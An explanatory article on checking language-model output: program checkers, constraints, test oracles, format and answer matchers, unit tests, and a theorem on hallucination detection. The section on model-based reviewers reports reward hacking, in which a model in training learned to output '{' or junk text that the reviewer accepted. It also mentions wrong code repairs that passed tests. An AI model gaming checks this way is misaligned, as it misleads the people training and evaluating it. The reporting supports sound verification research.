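# Self-checks on language model output and why open-ended language makes them hard

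## What a check on a model's answer consists of

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in response to a question, a document or an instruction. People use this text as answers, summaries, computer code, legal drafts and much else, but some of it is wrong. A fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported is called a *hallucination*, and it is hard to deal with because it usually reads just like the correct statements around it. This has led to interest in checks, which are procedures for deciding whether to accept a model's output.

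The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Hugging Face's programming guide *Generation with LLMs* describes this as calling the model repeatedly with its own output. If the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", a well-trained model assigns most of the probability to "Canberra", and in that sense its probabilities contain a good deal of knowledge. But "Sydney" gets some probability too, and no step looks anything up or compares the sentence with the world. If the software draws "Sydney", it adds the word to the text and continues generating.

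To add what the loop lacks, a check needs three things: a *specification*, which states what counts as a right output; evidence about whether the output meets the specification; and a procedure that takes the output and the evidence and returns a verdict. Namjoshi and Zuck's *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* defines these mathematically for ordinary programs. The specification is a set of pairs (x, y), where y is an acceptable output for the input x. The evidence, or witness, is an object w. The procedure is a function V(x, y, w) that returns true or false. The program, model or person that acts as V is the *verifier*.

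Their working example is sorting. Say a program receives the list 7, 3, 5 and returns 3, 5, 7. The specification requires the output to be in nondecreasing order and to contain exactly the elements of the input. The order requirement alone would accept 1, 2, 3, which is sorted but has different elements from the input. Testing the order takes one pass along the list. Testing for the same elements is about as much work as sorting, unless the program also returns a record of where each element came from. Here the record is 2, 3, 1, because the first output element was second in the input, the second was third, and the third was first. In one pass, the verifier looks up each place, confirms the number, and marks the place as used so that the program cannot use it twice.

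Factorization is even easier to check. Finding that 8,051 = 83 × 97 takes some searching, but confirming it takes one multiplication. The check still depends on the task. If the task was to find *prime* factors, multiplying is not enough, since 3 × 4 = 12 is also correct but 4 is not prime. Whether language models are similarly better at judging answers than at producing them (the *generation-verification gap*) is an empirical question.

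The verifier need not trust the program that supplies the evidence. A faulty sorting program may well produce a faulty record, but a wrong output will fail one of the tests whatever the record contains. Glesner, in *Using Program Checking to Ensure the Correctness of Compiler Implementations*, considers even a malicious program that supplies a bad certificate. If the verifier can still reconstruct a correct result from that certificate, and the result matches the program's output, the output is correct.

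Verifiers make two kinds of mistake. A *false accept* is a wrong output that the verifier passes, and a *false reject* is a right output that it fails. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* uses the older terms from decision theory, "miss" for a false accept and "false alarm" for a false reject. Many writers call a false accept a "false positive" because the verifier gave a positive verdict, but software testers often use the term for a false reject. In *Test Oracle Automation in the Era of LLMs* (Molina, Gorla and d'Amorim, 2025), for example, a false positive is correct behaviour that sets off an alarm. Anyone comparing published error rates therefore has to check which event counts as positive in each paper.

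A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong output, meaning that (x, y) belongs to the specification whenever V(x, y, w) is true. It is *complete* if every right output has some witness that gets it accepted. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. As Namjoshi and Zuck observe, a function that always returns false is sound but useless. Soundness is also relative to the specification, so a verifier that is sound for a specification requiring only sorted order would accept 1, 2, 3 in the example above.

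### Checking with a known specification

Program checkers, database constraints and test oracles are all older than language models, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. Manuel Blum introduced program checkers in 1988. Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, presented them at a conference, and Blum and Kannan (1995) is the journal version. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, reproduce the definition. Take a computational problem, a program P that purports to solve it and always halts, an input I, and a positive integer k that sets the desired confidence. A checker is a randomized program that may run P on inputs of its own choosing and that meets two conditions:

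- If P is correct on every input, the checker outputs CORRECT with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k.
- If P is wrong on I, the checker outputs BUGGY with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k.

With k = 10, the chance of error is at most one in 1,024. The conditions don't cover the case where P is right on I but wrong on some other input. The checker may then return either result, so BUGGY means that the program has a fault somewhere, not necessarily that its answer on I is wrong.

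The definition allows a trivial checker that solves the problem again with a correct program and compares the results. To exclude it, Kompella and Adleman require a useful checker to run much faster than any program for the problem, not counting its calls to P. Glesner argues that this requirement also makes the checker and the program less likely to share bugs, because a checker with fewer resources has to do something different.

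Kompella and Adleman's checker handles modular exponentiation, the computation of a^b mod m used in RSA encryption. It uses the identity a^b · a^f = a^(b+f). The checker picks f at random, calls P for all three powers, and tests whether the product of the first two equals the third modulo m. If P computes a^b incorrectly but is correct for most exponents, the other two powers will probably be correct, so the product won't match. Each round catches such an error with probability at least one half, and more rounds reduce the chance of missing it.

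The checker needs assurance that P is right for most exponents, and the identity alone cannot provide it. A program that returned 1 for every exponent would always pass the multiplication test, since 1 × 1 = 1. So preliminary tests also confirm simple cases directly, such as a^1 = a. Agreement among the program's answers is then evidence that they are true, because the right answers must satisfy a known identity and the checker has confirmed a few of them by other means. Agreement would be much weaker evidence if either condition were missing.

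Database designers write their specifications in advance, as *integrity constraints*. *Constraints*, a chapter in the manual for the widely used database system PostgreSQL, gives examples for a table of products. One constraint requires the price to be above zero. Another requires the discounted price to be below the regular one, and a "foreign key" requires every order to refer to a product that exists. If a user tries to store a row that violates a constraint, the system raises an error. The check is exact and takes little computation, but it misses most false records, because constraints exclude only records that could not be true. A clerk who types 4.99 instead of 49.90, for example, violates no constraint. Every verifier also needs a policy for cases it cannot decide. PostgreSQL accepts a row when the result of a test is unknown, so a missing price satisfies the first constraint unless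 the designer has separately forbidden empty values.

Mousavi and Termehchy (2023), in *Towards Consistent Language Models Using Declarative Constraints*, proposed applying constraints from databases to language models. They noted that this is difficult because a model stores what it has learned as numbers that are hard to interpret, and its users ask questions in ordinary language. A database, by contrast, stores facts in a form that people can read and query in a formal language.

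In software testing, a *test oracle* is the means of deciding whether a program's result is right. The term dates from a 1978 paper by William Howden. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a partial function from observed behaviour to true or false, so for some behaviour it gives no verdict. Researchers have made many advances in generating test inputs automatically, but knowing what the program should have done with those inputs remains the bottleneck. This is called the *test oracle problem*. To define soundness and completeness, Barr and colleagues assume a perfect oracle, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer. They add that it can be known only in the most trivial cases.

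Testers make do with partial oracles. They can treat a crash as an error in almost any program. They can also check a condition on a single operation, such as that an item just pushed onto a stack is now on top. In metamorphic testing, they compare several runs whose results should stand in a known relation. Where none of these checks is adequate, a person judges the output, drawing on expectations that may not be written down. Some tools try to infer the missing specification from the code or its comments, with mixed results. Up to 47% of the assertions generated by TOGA, a neural tool of this kind, were false alarms, according to the evaluation that Molina and colleagues cite.

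The older methods work best where somebody can say exactly what a right result is, which is often impossible for a language model's answer. Terragni (2026) notes in *From Untestable to Testable* that outputs are open-ended and highly sensitive to context, that one input can have several valid responses, and that the same input can give different outputs on different runs. Even human labellers may disagree about what is "correct". Namjoshi and Zuck end by listing a similar open question: how to certify a machine-learning model for a task whose specification is imprecise or incomplete.

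### What an answer can be checked for

Without a full specification, one can still check an answer for a narrower property, as long as one keeps track of which property that is. Suppose a user gives a model a leaflet that wrongly dates the opening of the Golden Gate Bridge to 1936, and asks for the year in one sentence. The model writes that the bridge opened in 1936. The answer *complies* with the instruction, and the leaflet *supports* it. If the model gives the same year whenever the user repeats the question, its answers are also *consistent* with one another. But the bridge opened in 1937, so the answer is not *true*. If the model had written 1937, the answer would have been true but unsupported, and a verifier specified to compare answers with the leaflet would have been correct to reject it.

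Consistency is the property that people most easily mistake for truth. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, though the contradiction doesn't show which. Agreement doesn't show that either answer is right, because both could be wrong.

Checks also differ in where their evidence comes from. A *self-check* uses only the model that wrote the answer, drawing on its judgement, its repeated answers, or its internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing an output. An *external check* uses something else, such as a program, a document, a proof checker (a program that confirms each step of a formal proof), another model or a person. Glesner's point about coinciding bugs applies to self-checks, because a model that has picked up the wrong year for the bridge will tend to write that year and then approve it. The exponentiation checker also calls the program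 under test, but the identity and the simple cases come from outside that program. For most factual claims, a self-check has no equivalent of either. External evidence can also be wrong, as the leaflet was.

### How often a flag is right

A verifier's error rates are hard to interpret without knowing what share of the claims it checks are false. If 20 of 1,000 claims are false, a verifier that catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones will flag 18 false claims and 49 true ones.

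| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| True claims | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The verifier raises 67 flags, and only 18 of them, about 27%, are correct. True claims outnumber false ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate on true claims can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

In general, if a fraction p of the claims is false, and the verifier catches a fraction c of those and wrongly flags a fraction r of the rest, then the share of flags that are right is pc / (pc + (1 − p)r). In this example, raising c to 100% would hardly help, since only 20 flags in 69, or 29%, would be right. Cutting r from 5% to 1% instead would raise the share to about 65%. The share also depends on p, which is a reason to be careful with published figures. On a test set where half the claims are false, about 95% of this verifier's flags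 would be right.

The check is still useful on the original 1,000 claims. It passes 933 of them, of which 2 are false, or about 0.2%, compared with 2% before the check. How useful it is depends largely on what happens to the flagged claims. A person can review those 67 instead of all 1,000 and still find 18 of the 20 errors. Software that deletes every flagged claim removes the same 18 errors but also 49 true statements.

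Readers mostly want whole answers to be right, and small error rates add up over a long answer. If an answer makes 30 independent claims, each with a 98% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.98^30, or about 55%. To raise that to 95%, each claim would have to be about 99.8% reliable. The same arithmetic applies to the verifier. If it wrongly flags 5% of true claims, independently, an entirely correct answer of 30 claims will get no flags only about 21% of the time. These calculations assume independence, but real mistakes probably cluster, since one wrong premise can make several sentences wrong. For the same average reliability, clustering would leave more answers entirely correct and put more errors into the others.

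## Why written rules do not cover open-ended language

Suppose someone with back pain asks a model about ibuprofen, a common painkiller, and gets this answer:

> Ibuprofen was patented in 1961. The UK limit without a prescription is 1,200 mg a day, or three 400 mg tablets. Ibuprofen is gentler on the stomach than aspirin. You should be fine taking it for your back.

The answer is short and mostly accurate. To check it with written rules, somebody would have to state in advance, for each sentence, a condition that a program can test.

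A program could check the first sentence by looking up the year in a table, but "patented" can refer to either the filing or the grant of a patent. According to Connelly (2017), in *A Brief History of Ibuprofen*, Stewart Adams and John Nicholson of the British company Boots filed for the patent in 1961 and obtained it the following year. The BBC's *The hangover that led to the discovery of ibuprofen* also dates the grant to 1962. The sentence is therefore true on one reading and a year off on the other. If the table has a single entry for "patent year", the result depends on which date its designer chose.

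The second sentence contains arithmetic, 3 × 400 = 1,200, which a program can check exactly. The limit is also right, but only for a particular place and time. The NHS's *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)* tells people to take no more than six 200 mg tablets or three 400 mg tablets in 24 hours, which is 1,200 mg either way. In New Zealand, 400 mg tablets need a prescription, according to Healthify's *Ibuprofen for adults*, so "three 400 mg tablets" would be no use to someone buying the drug there without one. In the UK, pharmacies could not sell ibuprofen without a prescription until 1983. A rule for this sentence must therefore specify a country and a period of validity, and somebody has to keep it up to date.

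The sentence also leaves out how far apart to take the tablets. The NHS tells people to wait at least four hours between doses, but even if every word in the sentence is correct, a reader could take "three 400 mg tablets" to mean all three at once. To catch this omission, a rule would have to list what an answer about dosage must contain, and a question about the drug's history would need a different list.

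The third sentence makes a comparison that can't be checked by looking up a single entry. It is probably true for ordinary painkilling doses of both drugs, but less clear for a full dose of ibuprofen compared with the small daily dose of aspirin that some people take for their heart. A verifier would have to choose the doses, the length of use and the kind of harm to compare, then find and weigh studies. The NHS lists stomach ulcers and bleeding among the possible serious side effects of ibuprofen, but doesn't say how it compares with aspirin. It also tells people not to take the two together, which the model should perhaps have mentioned to a reader who may already be taking aspirin.

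Whether the last sentence, "You should be fine", is safe advice depends on facts about the reader that are not in the answer. According to the NHS, ibuprofen may not suit people who are pregnant, have had a stomach ulcer, or have asthma or a heart, liver or kidney condition, among others. The same words can be reasonable advice for one person and dangerous for another, so no test of the words alone can separate the two cases.

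Even when there is a definite fact to test, people can state it in many ways. The same daily limit could appear as "1.2 g", "six of the ordinary tablets" or "one 400 mg tablet, up to three times a day". Official sources also use different terms. The NHS refers to an "allergic reaction" to aspirin, while the UK product information on emc, an online compendium of medicines, uses "hypersensitivity reactions". A rule has to treat different wordings of the same fact as equivalent, while distinguishing sentences that share almost every word, such as "take no more than three" and "take no fewer than three".

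### What writing down the rules would involve

The best-known attempt to write down everyday knowledge by hand is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. He and his colleagues wrote general facts in formal logic so that a program could draw conclusions from them. By its fourth decade, Cyc held tens of millions of assertions and had taken well over a thousand person-years of work.

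A single piece of medical advice shows where the effort goes. The NHS tells people to avoid ibuprofen during pregnancy unless a doctor or pharmacist has advised them to take it. In logic, this might read:

pregnant(x) ∧ ¬advised(x) → should_avoid(x, ibuprofen)

This rule is simple, but the program can apply it only if it can determine whether pregnant(x) is true. It needs a rule that a woman who is "expecting" is usually pregnant, but not if she is expecting a parcel. It needs another to determine from the question whether a man who writes "we're pregnant" is asking for himself or for his partner. Each of these rules has exceptions too. Cyc handles differences of place and time with "microtheories", which are groups of assertions that share assumptions, so one could hold the rules for the UK and another the rules for New Zealand. But people still have to write the rules, and something still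 has to translate the model's sentence into the same formal language, which introduces more errors.

No matter how large a knowledge base gets, it will lack most true statements, so its designers have to decide how to treat a missing one. The *closed-world assumption* treats anything missing as false, which suits a railway timetable, where a train that isn't listed doesn't run. The *open-world assumption* treats anything missing as unknown, which suits general knowledge much better. Suppose a knowledge base has the date of the patent application for ibuprofen but not the date Boots first sold the drug in the UK, 1969. A verifier that makes the closed-world assumption will reject the true claim that sales began in 1969. One that makes the open-world assumption will return "unknown" for both that claim and the false claim that sales began in 1979.

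An open-world verifier can reject a claim only if its knowledge base contradicts that claim. The entry "Boots filed the application in 1961" does not by itself contradict "Boots filed the application in 1963", because the company might have filed twice. The verifier also needs a rule that each application has exactly one filing date. Designers therefore have to choose between a verifier that rejects true claims missing from its knowledge base and one that gives no verdict on much of what a model writes.

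### Checks on the form of an output

Written rules work much better on narrower properties, the most common of which is format. Software that uses a model's output often asks for it in JSON, a text format in which each value has a named field. A *schema* states which fields must be present and what type of value each must hold. For the ibuprofen answer, a schema might require a field "max_daily_mg" with a whole number between 0 and 4,000. A program can test this instantly and without error, but it will accept both 1200 and 2400, so passing the test does not show that the dose is correct.

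In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) measured how much a format check can miss. Ray generated 500 incorrect calls to other software for simple tasks, such as scheduling an event or sending an email. A checker that tested only for the required fields accepted 437 of them. Also checking the tool's name cut this to 374, and checking the values in the fields halved it to 187. Rejecting extra fields, duplicate fields and any text around the JSON caught the rest. The first checker was deliberately weak, so its 87% acceptance rate is not an estimate of the error rate of working software. The largest improvement came from checking the values, which was possible only because Ray had written the tasks and knew the correct values.

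*Constrained decoding* enforces a format as the model writes. At each step, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and rescales the rest to add up to one. Suppose the text so far ends with the field name "max_daily_mg", and the model gives "1200" a probability of 0.3, "2400" a probability of 0.1 and "It", as in "It depends on", a probability of 0.6. (Treat each as one token for simplicity.) The schema requires a number, which rules out "It", so the probabilities become 0.75 for "1200" and 0.25 for "2400". If the model finishes within its length limit, the output is certain to fit the schema. But constrained decoding does not make the number more likely to be right, and here it has removed the model's most probable answer, that the limit varies. Designers can avoid forcing a number by also allowing "unknown"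 in the field.

Several programming tools offer such controls. DSPy, PDL and LMQL let programmers specify the type of an output, and LMQL also has built-in functions for conditions such as a word count (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*).

Word filters are cruder. They reliably reject any output that contains a listed word or phrase, but the presence of a word is weak evidence about meaning. A filter that blocks the letters "kill" will reject "Ibuprofen is a painkiller". A filter that matches only whole words will accept that sentence but miss "killing" unless somebody adds it. A filter meant to stop careless medical reassurance might list "you should be fine" but pass "there's nothing to worry about".

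Mousavi and Termehchy proposed borrowing declarative constraints from databases. These constraints can relate several facts to one another. For example, one could require that a patent be granted no earlier than it was filed. It would reject "filed in 1962 and granted in 1961", but it would accept wrong dates if their order was possible.

### Separating the parts of an instruction that rules can check

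Many instructions combine conditions that a program can test with others that it can't. Su and colleagues built a verifier, NSVIF, to separate the two. It tests only whether an output complies with an instruction, so a well-formatted answer with the wrong dose would pass.

Suppose the instruction for the ibuprofen answer was "Use fewer than 50 words and a neutral tone, and if you give a dose, include the word 'pharmacist'." NSVIF first has a language model list the constraints and write a logical formula that combines them. Here the constraints would be A (fewer than 50 words), B (neutral tone), C (gives a dose) and D (contains "pharmacist"), and the formula would be A ∧ B ∧ (C → D). The language model then classifies each constraint as logical or semantic. For a logical constraint such as A or D, it writes a short Python program to test the output. For a semantic one such as B, it writes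 a prompt for a model to judge the output. Finally, Z3, a widely used program for deciding logical formulas, combines the results. The ibuprofen answer has 37 words and gives a dose, but doesn't contain "pharmacist". So A and C are true, D is false, and the answer fails regardless of how its tone is judged.

Checking the tone still requires a model because nobody can write down the boundary between neutral and reassuring as a rule that a program could apply. People and models both learn it from examples. People also disagree about it, so a verdict on tone depends on the model that gave it. Constraint C is a borderline case because a program could search for a number followed by "mg" but would miss "two tablets at bedtime".

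To measure the benefit, Su and colleagues built 820 test cases from English writing tasks. The output followed the instructions in 391 cases and broke at least one constraint in the other 429. They first gave the whole problem to GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, with one example of each kind in the prompt. It accepted 347 (81%) of the 429 noncompliant outputs, many of which had the right topic and tone but the wrong number of words. NSVIF, using the same model, accepted 23.

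| Verifier (all using GPT-4.1) | False accepts, of 429 | False rejects, of 391 |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges the whole output | 347 | 2 |
| Model judges each constraint, Z3 combines the verdicts | 81 | 49 |
| NSVIF, with programs for logical constraints | 23 | 18 |

Most of the improvement came from splitting up the instruction, but the programs also helped considerably. GPT-4.1 tended to estimate the number of words instead of counting them as a program would. Newer models may well count better, though a program will always need less compute.

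Most of NSVIF's remaining errors came from the steps that a model carried out. In all 23 false accepts, GPT-4.1 changed the text while passing it to the checking program, and the changed text satisfied the instruction. In 12 of the 18 false rejects, it misjudged a semantic constraint. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, was much worse at classifying constraints, and misclassified at least one in 508 of the 820 instructions. For example, it treated writing topics as logical constraints and wrote programs that tested whether a text was about education by looking for the word "education". With GPT-4o-mini, NSVIF gave the correct verdict in 60.4% of cases, compared with 54.1% for the model judging on its own, but it accepted only 24.5% of the compliant outputs, compared with 95.9% for the model on its own.

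These results probably overstate how well the method would do on ordinary requests, because the constraints that are hardest to check are also hard to put in a benchmark. Su and colleagues used only two kinds of semantic constraint, topic and tone, because these were the least subjective available. They left out clarity and fluency because people disagree about them too much to label the outputs.

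### Comparing an answer with a known one

Rules seem more likely to work when each question has a short correct answer already on record. An *answer matcher* extracts the final answer from a model's output, puts it into a standard form and tests whether it equals the recorded one. Researchers use matchers to score models on mathematics tests and to train models by rewarding each answer that matches. This reward is called a *verifiable reward* because an automatic check computes it.

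The matcher still has to recognize different ways of writing the same answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested how well three widely used matchers do this. They had models answer 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets, which produced 8,000 answers. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer was equivalent to the recorded one. To check GPT-4o's judgments, two people independently judged 1,000 examples, including some from a fifth dataset covering general science. GPT-4o agreed closely with them (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

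The main comparison used answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the strongest model in the study. *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are right, and *recall* is the share of right answers that the matcher accepts, so a recall of 86% means that the matcher falsely rejects 14% of right answers. On mathematics, precision was above 99% in every case but one, which was 98.8%. Recall was lower and varied a good deal:

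| Recall (%) | Verl | Qwen-Math | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 92 | 95 | 95 |
| DeepscaleR | 86 | 94 | 94 |
| ORZ-Math | 89 | 94 | 95 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 78 | 86 | 88 |
| Average for mathematics | 86 | 92 | 93 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 35 | 58 | 47 |

The 86% that Huang and colleagues give as the average recall of rule-based matchers is the figure for Verl, the simplest of the three, which relies mainly on comparing strings of characters. The other two interpret mathematical notation and average 92% and 93%, but they still rejected some plainly correct answers. In one case, the recorded answer to a question about an angle was π/4 and the model answered 45°. In another, the recorded answer was C(n, 4), the number of ways to choose four things from n, and the model wrote n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24.

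Recall also fell as the models got stronger. With the Hugging Face matcher, it averaged 92% for the two models that reason at length before answering and was higher for the two weaker ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to stronger models solving harder problems, whose answers tend to have more complicated forms. Today's models are far stronger than any of these, so the same matchers may now reject a larger share of correct answers. On general science, where answers may include units or a few words, every matcher rejected at least 42% of correct answers.

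Precision, like the share of flags that are right, depends on how many of the answers are wrong. If 800 of 1,000 answers are right, a matcher with 93% recall and 99% precision accepts 744 right answers and about 8 wrong ones. Those 8 are about 4% of the 200 wrong answers, so the matcher is a little less strict than "99%" suggests, though still very good.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, studied the same problem by examining rejected answers. They had a smaller DeepSeek model answer each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times, and collected about 226,000 answers that were in the required format but that a matcher called Prime Verifier had marked wrong. Two language models then reviewed each answer, and if both labelled it correct, Xu and colleagues counted it as a false reject. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected answers, or 38.5%, were right. They checked 200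 of these by hand and judged 199 of them correct.

This 38.5% is a share of the matcher's rejections, not of all right answers. There were about a million answers in total. If the matcher accepted most of the rest and was usually correct, it rejected roughly one right answer in ten, which is consistent with the recall Huang and colleagues found.

The most common cause was ordinary language in either the model's answer or the recorded one. Formatting was second, and differences in notation, such as writing a range as an interval or as an inequality, were third.

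Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, isolated the effect of formatting and notation by applying metamorphic testing to the matchers. Xin rewrote 4,990 recorded answers in ways that could not change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or replacing a fraction with an equal decimal. Any rejection was therefore certainly an error, and nobody had to judge the case. Xin scored each matcher only on forms it was supposed to handle. Four matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites. Two of them were configurations of the same library, Math-Verify, and gave different results on 49.9% of the cases. Anyone comparing two models' published scores would therefore want to know which matcher produced each score and how it was configured, but papers rarely report this.

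For the default configuration of Math-Verify, 93% of the failures came from spaces and punctuation, which are mostly easy to fix. Real models also don't produce every kind of rewrite equally often, so 53.8% is not the rate at which that matcher would accept right answers in use. The most common problem Xu and colleagues found was answers that contain ordinary language. This is much harder to fix with more rules because, as in the ibuprofen example, such answers can be paraphrased in unlimited ways.

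Xin also traced a false accept to a matcher that treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than one part in 10,000. This tolerance is sensible for a rounded measurement, but it makes the matcher accept 10,001 when the right answer is 10,000. Xin tested answers that were off by one and found that the matcher accepted none of them when the right answer was below 10,000 and all of them when it was 10,000 or more. No single tolerance suits every question, because whether an answer that is off by one is wrong depends on whether the question asks for a count or an estimate.

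### Replacing the matcher with a model

Language models can recognize that 45° and π/4 are the same angle, so one remedy is to have a model compare the answers. Huang and colleagues tried this by having a model review only the answers that the matcher rejected. With a small general-purpose model as the reviewer, average recall on mathematics rose by about three points. Precision fell slightly, with the largest drop on the hardest dataset, from 98.8% to 95.4%.

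They then used the arrangement to train another model, Qwen2.5-7B. Its average score on six mathematics tests was 55.0 after training with the matcher alone and 57.3 after training with both the matcher and the small model. They thought a better reviewer would probably help further, so they trained the small model specifically to check answers. On the cases the matcher had rejected, the small model's recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%.

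But with this improved reviewer, the score was only 55.6. After about 450 rounds of training, the rewards rose sharply while the answers got worse, according to GPT-4o, which Huang and colleagues used as an independent judge. The model in training had learned to produce a single character such as "{", or a long stretch of meaningless text, which the reviewer accepted. Learning to satisfy a check without doing the task is called *reward hacking*. In a similar experiment on general science, the model scored 36.4% on a test before training and 35.9% after.

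The matcher had no such weakness, because "{" does not equal the recorded answer however the rules process it. Because the matcher is strict, it rejects junk but also some correct answers. A model that recognizes correct answers in different wording has to interpret the text, and some text can cause it to misinterpret.

To find out how common this is, Huang and colleagues tested a range of models on 13 kinds of junk answers to 471 problems. One general-purpose 1.5-billion-parameter model accepted 78% of the answers that contained only an empty explanation. Even the reviewer that had worked well in training accepted 24% of the "empty symbol" answers. They suspect that the model being trained was too weak to exploit this weakness, so the reviewer may not work as well with a stronger model. Larger models were generally harder to fool, with exceptions. The most resistant were two versions of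 xVerify, which output a verdict without writing any reasoning. The larger version accepted about 1% or less of each main kind of junk, and the researchers saw no sign of reward hacking when they trained a model with it.

A verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers poorly predicted how reliable it would remain in training, where the answers change in response to its judgments.

### Unit tests

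A program can often check computer code by running it, without comparing the code to a recorded answer. A *unit test* calls a piece of code with a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Two programs that look completely different will both pass if they behave correctly, so paraphrase is no longer a problem. But the tests cover only a few inputs, so code that is wrong only on other inputs will still pass.

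Say a model has to write a function that takes the strength of a tablet in milligrams and returns how many tablets make up 1,200 mg. There are two tests: 200 should give 6, and 400 should give 3. A correct function divides 1,200 by the strength. The following one also passes both tests:

```
def tablets(strength):
    return 6 if strength == 200 else 3
```

For a strength of 300, it returns 3 instead of 4. A third test would catch this error, but another wrong function would still pass all three.

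Published evidence suggests that incorrect programs often pass their tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, collects figures for several standard tests of programming ability. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, about 80 times as many unit tests, models' measured success rates fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. SWE-bench Verified uses real faults in open-source software, with tests that the repaired program must pass. An automated attacker constructed an incorrect repair that passed these tests on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with a single attempt, and on 28.5% when it could keep trying. That experiment deliberately looked for wrong repairs, so it shows how many tasks have gaps in their tests. A model honestly trying to fix the faults would produce wrong repairs that pass less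 often.

Ray's small experiment shows how much a verifier's results depend on which tests it runs. The experiment used 20 programs for four problems, and 16 of the programs were wrong. A weak checker ran only the visible tests and accepted programs that merely printed the expected result. It passed all 16 wrong programs. A stricter checker also ran hidden tests and required the function to return the right value. It rejected all 16. Both checkers accepted the four correct programs.

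More tests do not always make a verifier more accurate, because a test can be wrong. On MBPP, another set of short problems, extended tests rejected some programs that the original tests had accepted, but inspection found that only about half of those programs were wrong. Tests written by a language model did worse. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to close gaps were defective and rejected the known correct repair.

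## What has been proved about detecting false statements

All the checks in the previous section required someone to write down a rule, a test or a right answer. A program could perhaps learn to recognize false statements from examples instead, since mostly true text is easy to collect. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked whether a program with unlimited computing power could do this.

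The problem is set up as a game. A *world* is the set of statements that are true in it. The detector has a list of possible worlds but is not told which one is real. At each step, an adversary shows it one true statement. The adversary chooses the order and may repeat statements, but must eventually show every true one. The detector can also check whether the language model would ever produce a given statement. It then guesses whether the model hallucinates, meaning that at least one of the model's possible outputs is false. The detector succeeds *in the limit* if all its guesses are right from some step onwards, even if nobody can tell when it has reached that step.

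In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied a similar game in which the learner has to identify the real world, and in 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections of worlds allow this. Karbasi and colleagues proved that detection is possible for exactly the same collections. Angluin's condition is so restrictive that most researchers regard it as an impossibility result.

### Why true examples are not enough

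To see the difficulty in a small case, suppose statement n is "this equation has at least n solutions", for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the equation has exactly three solutions, the true statements are {1, 2, 3}. The possible worlds are {1, …, n} for each n, plus the set of all natural numbers, for an equation with infinitely many solutions. A language model that will assert any of these statements therefore hallucinates in every world except the infinite one.

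The adversary can defeat any detector as follows:

1. Show statement 1 over and over. This is a legitimate way to present the world {1}, so a successful detector must at some step return "hallucinates".
2. When it does, show statement 2, then keep repeating 1 and 2. This is a legitimate way to present {1, 2}, so the detector must return "hallucinates" again.
3. When it does, add statement 3, and continue in the same way for ever.

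If the detector stops returning "hallucinates" at some stage, the adversary never adds another number, so the real world is finite and the detector is wrong about it. Otherwise every number eventually appears, so the real world is the infinite one, where the model makes no errors. But the detector has then returned "hallucinates" infinitely many times, so it never settles on the right verdict.

The argument also works without repetition. Suppose all odd numbers are true in every world, and the worlds differ only in whether finitely many even numbers are true. The adversary can then show new odd numbers while waiting for the detector.

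Angluin's condition requires each world to have a *tell-tale*, a finite set of its statements that no smaller possible world contains in full. In the equation example, {n} is a tell-tale for {1, …, n}, because any world that contains n also contains every number below it. Detection fails because the infinite world has no tell-tale. Any finite set of numbers has a largest member m, and the smaller world {1, …, m} contains the whole set. If the infinite world were not possible, detection would be easy, since this model would hallucinate in every remaining world. Any finite collection of worlds satisfies the condition.

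In general, true examples can rule out a world that omits a true statement, but they can't rule out one that includes all the true statements and some false ones. A statement that hasn't appeared may be false, or the adversary may not have presented it yet. Designers of knowledge bases face the same problem when they choose between the closed-world and open-world assumptions.

The proof that detection and identification are equivalent shows how to build each from the other. A detector can use a method for identifying the world by searching a list of all statements, checking more of them at each step, for one that the model would produce but that is false in the currently identified world. Conversely, a method for identifying the world can use a detector to eliminate candidates. It discards every candidate that lacks a statement already shown, then runs the detector on each remaining candidate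 as if that candidate were a model's set of outputs. The detector will eventually flag any candidate that contains a false statement, so the first candidate on the list to survive both tests will eventually be the real world.

The theorem is about verdicts on a whole model, which may have infinitely many possible outputs. Users more often want to know whether one particular statement is false. The theorem's standard is trivial to meet in that case, because a detector can call the statement false until the adversary shows it and true from then on. Its verdict is always right eventually, but the method is useless because at any moment it rejects every true statement that has not yet appeared. Success in the limit is therefore a very weak requirement, which makes the impossibility result more striking but also means that a positive result of the same kind may have little practical value.

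### Adding false examples

Karbasi and colleagues also proved that detection in the limit is possible if the adversary has to show every statement, true or false, with a correct label. This holds for every *countable* collection of worlds, meaning one that can be put in a numbered list.

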